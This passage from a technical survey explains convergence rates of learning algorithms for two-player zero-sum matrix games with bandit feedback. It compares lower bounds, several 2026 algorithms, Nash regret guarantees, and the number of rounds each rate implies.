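Reversing the sign of $\theta$ changes this cost by $4\delta\theta$. At $\theta = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$ the change is 0.02, which takes on the order of 2,500 plays to detect. At $\delta = 0.01$ it takes 250,000. When the column player plays well enough that $\delta = 0$, the cost is exactly one half for either sign of $\theta$, so the row player learns nothing however long it plays.

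The exponents follow from adding up the evidence. A round provides evidence about the sign of $\theta$ in proportion to $(\delta_t \theta)^2$, and the row player needs a total of order 1. Suppose both players must keep the gap near $t^{-a}$ in every round. Then $\delta_t$ is at most about $t^{-a}$, and the row player must detect a $\theta$ of about $T^{-a}$ by round $T$. The total evidence is of order

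$$T^{1-2a} \cdot T^{-2a} = T^{1-4a},$$

which stays above a constant only if $a \le 1/4$.

If the guarantee only has to hold in expectation, the column player can use a large $\delta$ with probability $t^{-a}$ and play its equilibrium strategy otherwise. The average of $\delta_t^2$ is then about $t^{-a}$ instead of $t^{-2a}$, so the total evidence is of order $T^{1-3a}$ and the limit rises to $a = 1/3$.

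### Two algorithms that reach the limit

Fiegel and colleagues base an algorithm on this idea of rare large deviations. In round $t$, with probability $t^{-1/3}$, both players explore by playing and updating the bandit algorithm EXP3-IX. In every other round, both play the average of the strategies EXP3-IX has used so far and ignore the payoff.

After a million rounds, the players have explored about 15,000 times. The averages then have an error of order $1/\sqrt{15{,}000} \approx 0.008$, and the chance of exploring in the next round, when play may be poor, is 0.01. These two sources of error are nearly equal. If the players explored with probability $t^{-1/2}$ instead, they would have explored only 2,000 times, and the error of the averages would be about 0.022.

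The algorithm is somewhat artificial. The players must share a random number at the start so that they explore in the same rounds, and Fiegel and colleagues concede that the players learn nothing from the other rounds, which serve only to satisfy the guarantee.

Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, do without the shared number. Their rule converges at a rate of $T^{-1/4}$ with high probability, up to logarithmic factors, and the players don't have to know in advance how long they will play. Each player follows importance-weighted payoff estimates and adds a bonus of $\tau / x_\kappa$ to the payoff of each action $\kappa$, where $x_\kappa$ is the action's probability. The bonus grows without limit as the probability shrinks, so every action stays in use.

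If the opponent's strategy is fixed and $\tau$ is small, the probability of an action whose payoff is $\Delta$ below the best settles at about $\tau/\Delta$. The action therefore lowers the player's expected payoff by about $\tau$ per round, whether $\Delta$ is moderate or large. At $\tau = 0.01$, an action whose payoff is 0.5 below the best keeps a probability of about 2%. Under the rule, $\tau$ shrinks roughly like $t^{-1/4}$ and the step size roughly like $t^{-3/4}$, and the rate for $\tau$ determines the error.

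The rule also limits the effect of noisy estimates. A single payoff between 0 and 1 changes the probability of the chosen action by at most roughly the step size times that probability. Under exponential weights, by contrast, the importance-weighted estimate for a rare action could change that action's probability by a large factor in one round.

The same rate also holds for some games with several moves. Fiegel and colleagues extend their rule to extensive-form games, where players take turns and may not see everything that has happened. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) obtains $t^{-1/4}$ for games with a changing state, where the best earlier exponent was just below $1/9$.

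### What seeing the opponent's action buys

The lower bound fails if the row player can see which column the column player chose. In rounds where the row player chose up and the column player chose left, the row player's payoff is 1 with probability $2/3 - \theta$, so it can estimate $\theta$ directly even when the column player is exactly at equilibrium. The error of this estimate shrinks like $T^{-1/2}$.

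A remaining obstacle is that some payoffs may matter only in combinations that good players avoid. Hait and colleagues illustrate this with a game whose table lists the row player's average losses, where $\theta$ is small, positive and unknown.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 | $-\theta$ |
| Row 3 | 0 | $\theta$ | 0 |

The pair (row 3, column 3) has a gap of $2\theta$. To measure $\theta$, the players must play (row 2, column 3) or (row 3, column 2), where the gap is more than 1. Players in a game may therefore have to try bad combinations to judge a good one, unlike a gambler, who learns how good a slot machine is by playing it.

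Hait and colleagues nevertheless achieve a rate of $t^{-1/2}$ with high probability. Their players estimate the payoff table from the latest block of rounds, add a logarithmic penalty that keeps every action in use, and play the equilibrium of the resulting game throughout the next block, which is twice as long. The penalty also prevents any action's probability from growing by more than a factor of $16d$ between blocks, where $d$ is the number of actions per player, so the players always have enough data on the actions they are about to use.

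With this method the gap is of order $d^2/\sqrt{t}$, apart from logarithms. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) improves it to $\sqrt{d/t}$, which matches the lower bound for a gambler with $d$ slot machines. For ten actions and an error of 0.01, this reduces the number of rounds from order $10^8$ to order $10^5$. Players use running averages of auxiliary strategies, which they update in the background. When an auxiliary strategy relies heavily on actions that the players rarely take, its updates get less weight, which limits the noise.

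Both methods require the two players to follow the same procedure. Because the players see the same actions and payoffs, each can calculate the other's strategy, which Zhang's method requires. Fiegel and colleagues define "uncoupled" more narrowly, and their definition excludes such rules.

### Earning the value of the game

A player who cannot rely on its opponent to follow the same procedure may care more about its earnings than about convergence. Nash regret compares those earnings with the value of the game, $v$, which an equilibrium strategy guarantees against any opponent:

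$$R_T = T v - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the player's realised payoff in round $t$. It is a weaker standard than ordinary regret. In matching pennies, a player who tosses a fair coin has no Nash regret against an opponent who always shows heads, but its ordinary regret grows by 1 per round. Nash regret can even be negative if the opponent plays badly.

A player who does not see the opponent's actions cannot in general keep Nash regret below order $\sqrt{T}$, even if the player knows that the game is on a certain finite list of two-by-two games. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) shows that a player who sees the opponent's actions can keep Nash regret below $C \log^2(eT)$ against any opponent in every finite zero-sum game, where the constant $C$ depends on the game. Earlier work using realised payoffs had achieved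 this only for two-by-two games.

Playing the equilibrium of the estimated game isn't enough, because the estimate is slightly wrong and an opponent can exploit the same error every round. Zhang's player therefore makes a small adjustment after each round to do better against the column the opponent just used, and it allows larger adjustments where its estimates are less certain. If the opponent keeps favouring a column, the player gradually shifts against it and earns more than the value of the game, which offsets the earlier losses. An opponent can also avoid some columns to prevent the player from learning about them. The player assumes the highest possible payoff for each entry in those columns until it has seen that entry often enough.

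The constant $C$ can be very large when payoffs are nearly tied. An older guarantee, of order $\sqrt{nmT}$ for a game with $n$ rows and $m$ columns, does not depend on the payoffs, so it may be better in such games for any realistic number of rounds.

### Choosing from a continuous set

Some players choose prices or resource allocations from a continuous range. In *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics*, Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study zero-sum games in which each player picks a point from a convex set and the payoff is linear in each player's choice. Their learning rule converges at rate $T^{-1/4}$ with high probability, even though neither player sees the other's choices.

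Each player compares the payoff at its current average strategy with the payoff after moving a small fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards a test point. The difference divided by $\lambda$ estimates how the test point would perform. The opponent's test moves add noise to the comparison, but they are equally small, so the noise stays bounded after dividing by $\lambda$.

This rate is not directly comparable with the rates for finite games, because the players here observe the exact payoff of the points they chose. In a finite game, that would mean observing the expected payoff of the two mixed strategies instead of the payoff of one random pair of actions.

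### From exponents to rounds

The table converts each rate into the number of rounds needed for an error of 0.01. The conversion ignores constants, the number of actions and logarithmic factors, except for the $\log^2 T$ in the last row. For Nash regret, the error is the average shortfall per round.

| Feedback | Guarantee | Rate | Rounds for 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff vector | Average or last iterate | $T^{-1}$ | 100 |
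| Realised payoff | Average strategies | $T^{-1/2}$ | 10,000 |
| Realised payoff | Last iterate, in expectation | $T^{-1/3}$ | 1 million |
| Realised payoff | Last iterate, with high probability | $T^{-1/4}$ | 100 million |
| Realised payoff and opponent's action | Last iterate, with high probability | $T^{-1/2}$ | 10,000 |
| Exact payoff of chosen points, convex sets | Last iterate, with high probability | $T^{-1/4}$ | 100 million |
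| Realised payoff | Nash regret per round, any opponent | $T^{-1/2}$ | 10,000 |
| Realised payoff and opponent's action | Nash regret per round, any opponent | $(\log^2 T)/T$ | 8,100 |

At one round per second, 10,000 rounds take less than three hours, a million take twelve days and 100 million take just over three years. For Nash regret, seeing the opponent's actions makes little difference to the number of rounds needed at an error of 0.01, but at 0.001 it reduces that number from a million to about 140,000.

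The ignored constants can be very large. For the algorithm that explores with probability $t^{-1/3}$, Fiegel and colleagues' bound guarantees an expected gap of 0.01 in a two-by-two game only after about $2 \times 10^{17}$ rounds. Such bounds are usually pessimistic, and the exponents seem more reliable. Hait and colleagues ran six algorithms for ten million rounds on two simulated security games, one with 61 and 21 actions for the two players and the other with 39 and 35. For most algorithms, the gap shrank at about the predicted rate. Hait and colleagues' own method, which uses the opponent's actions, consistently had the smallest gap.
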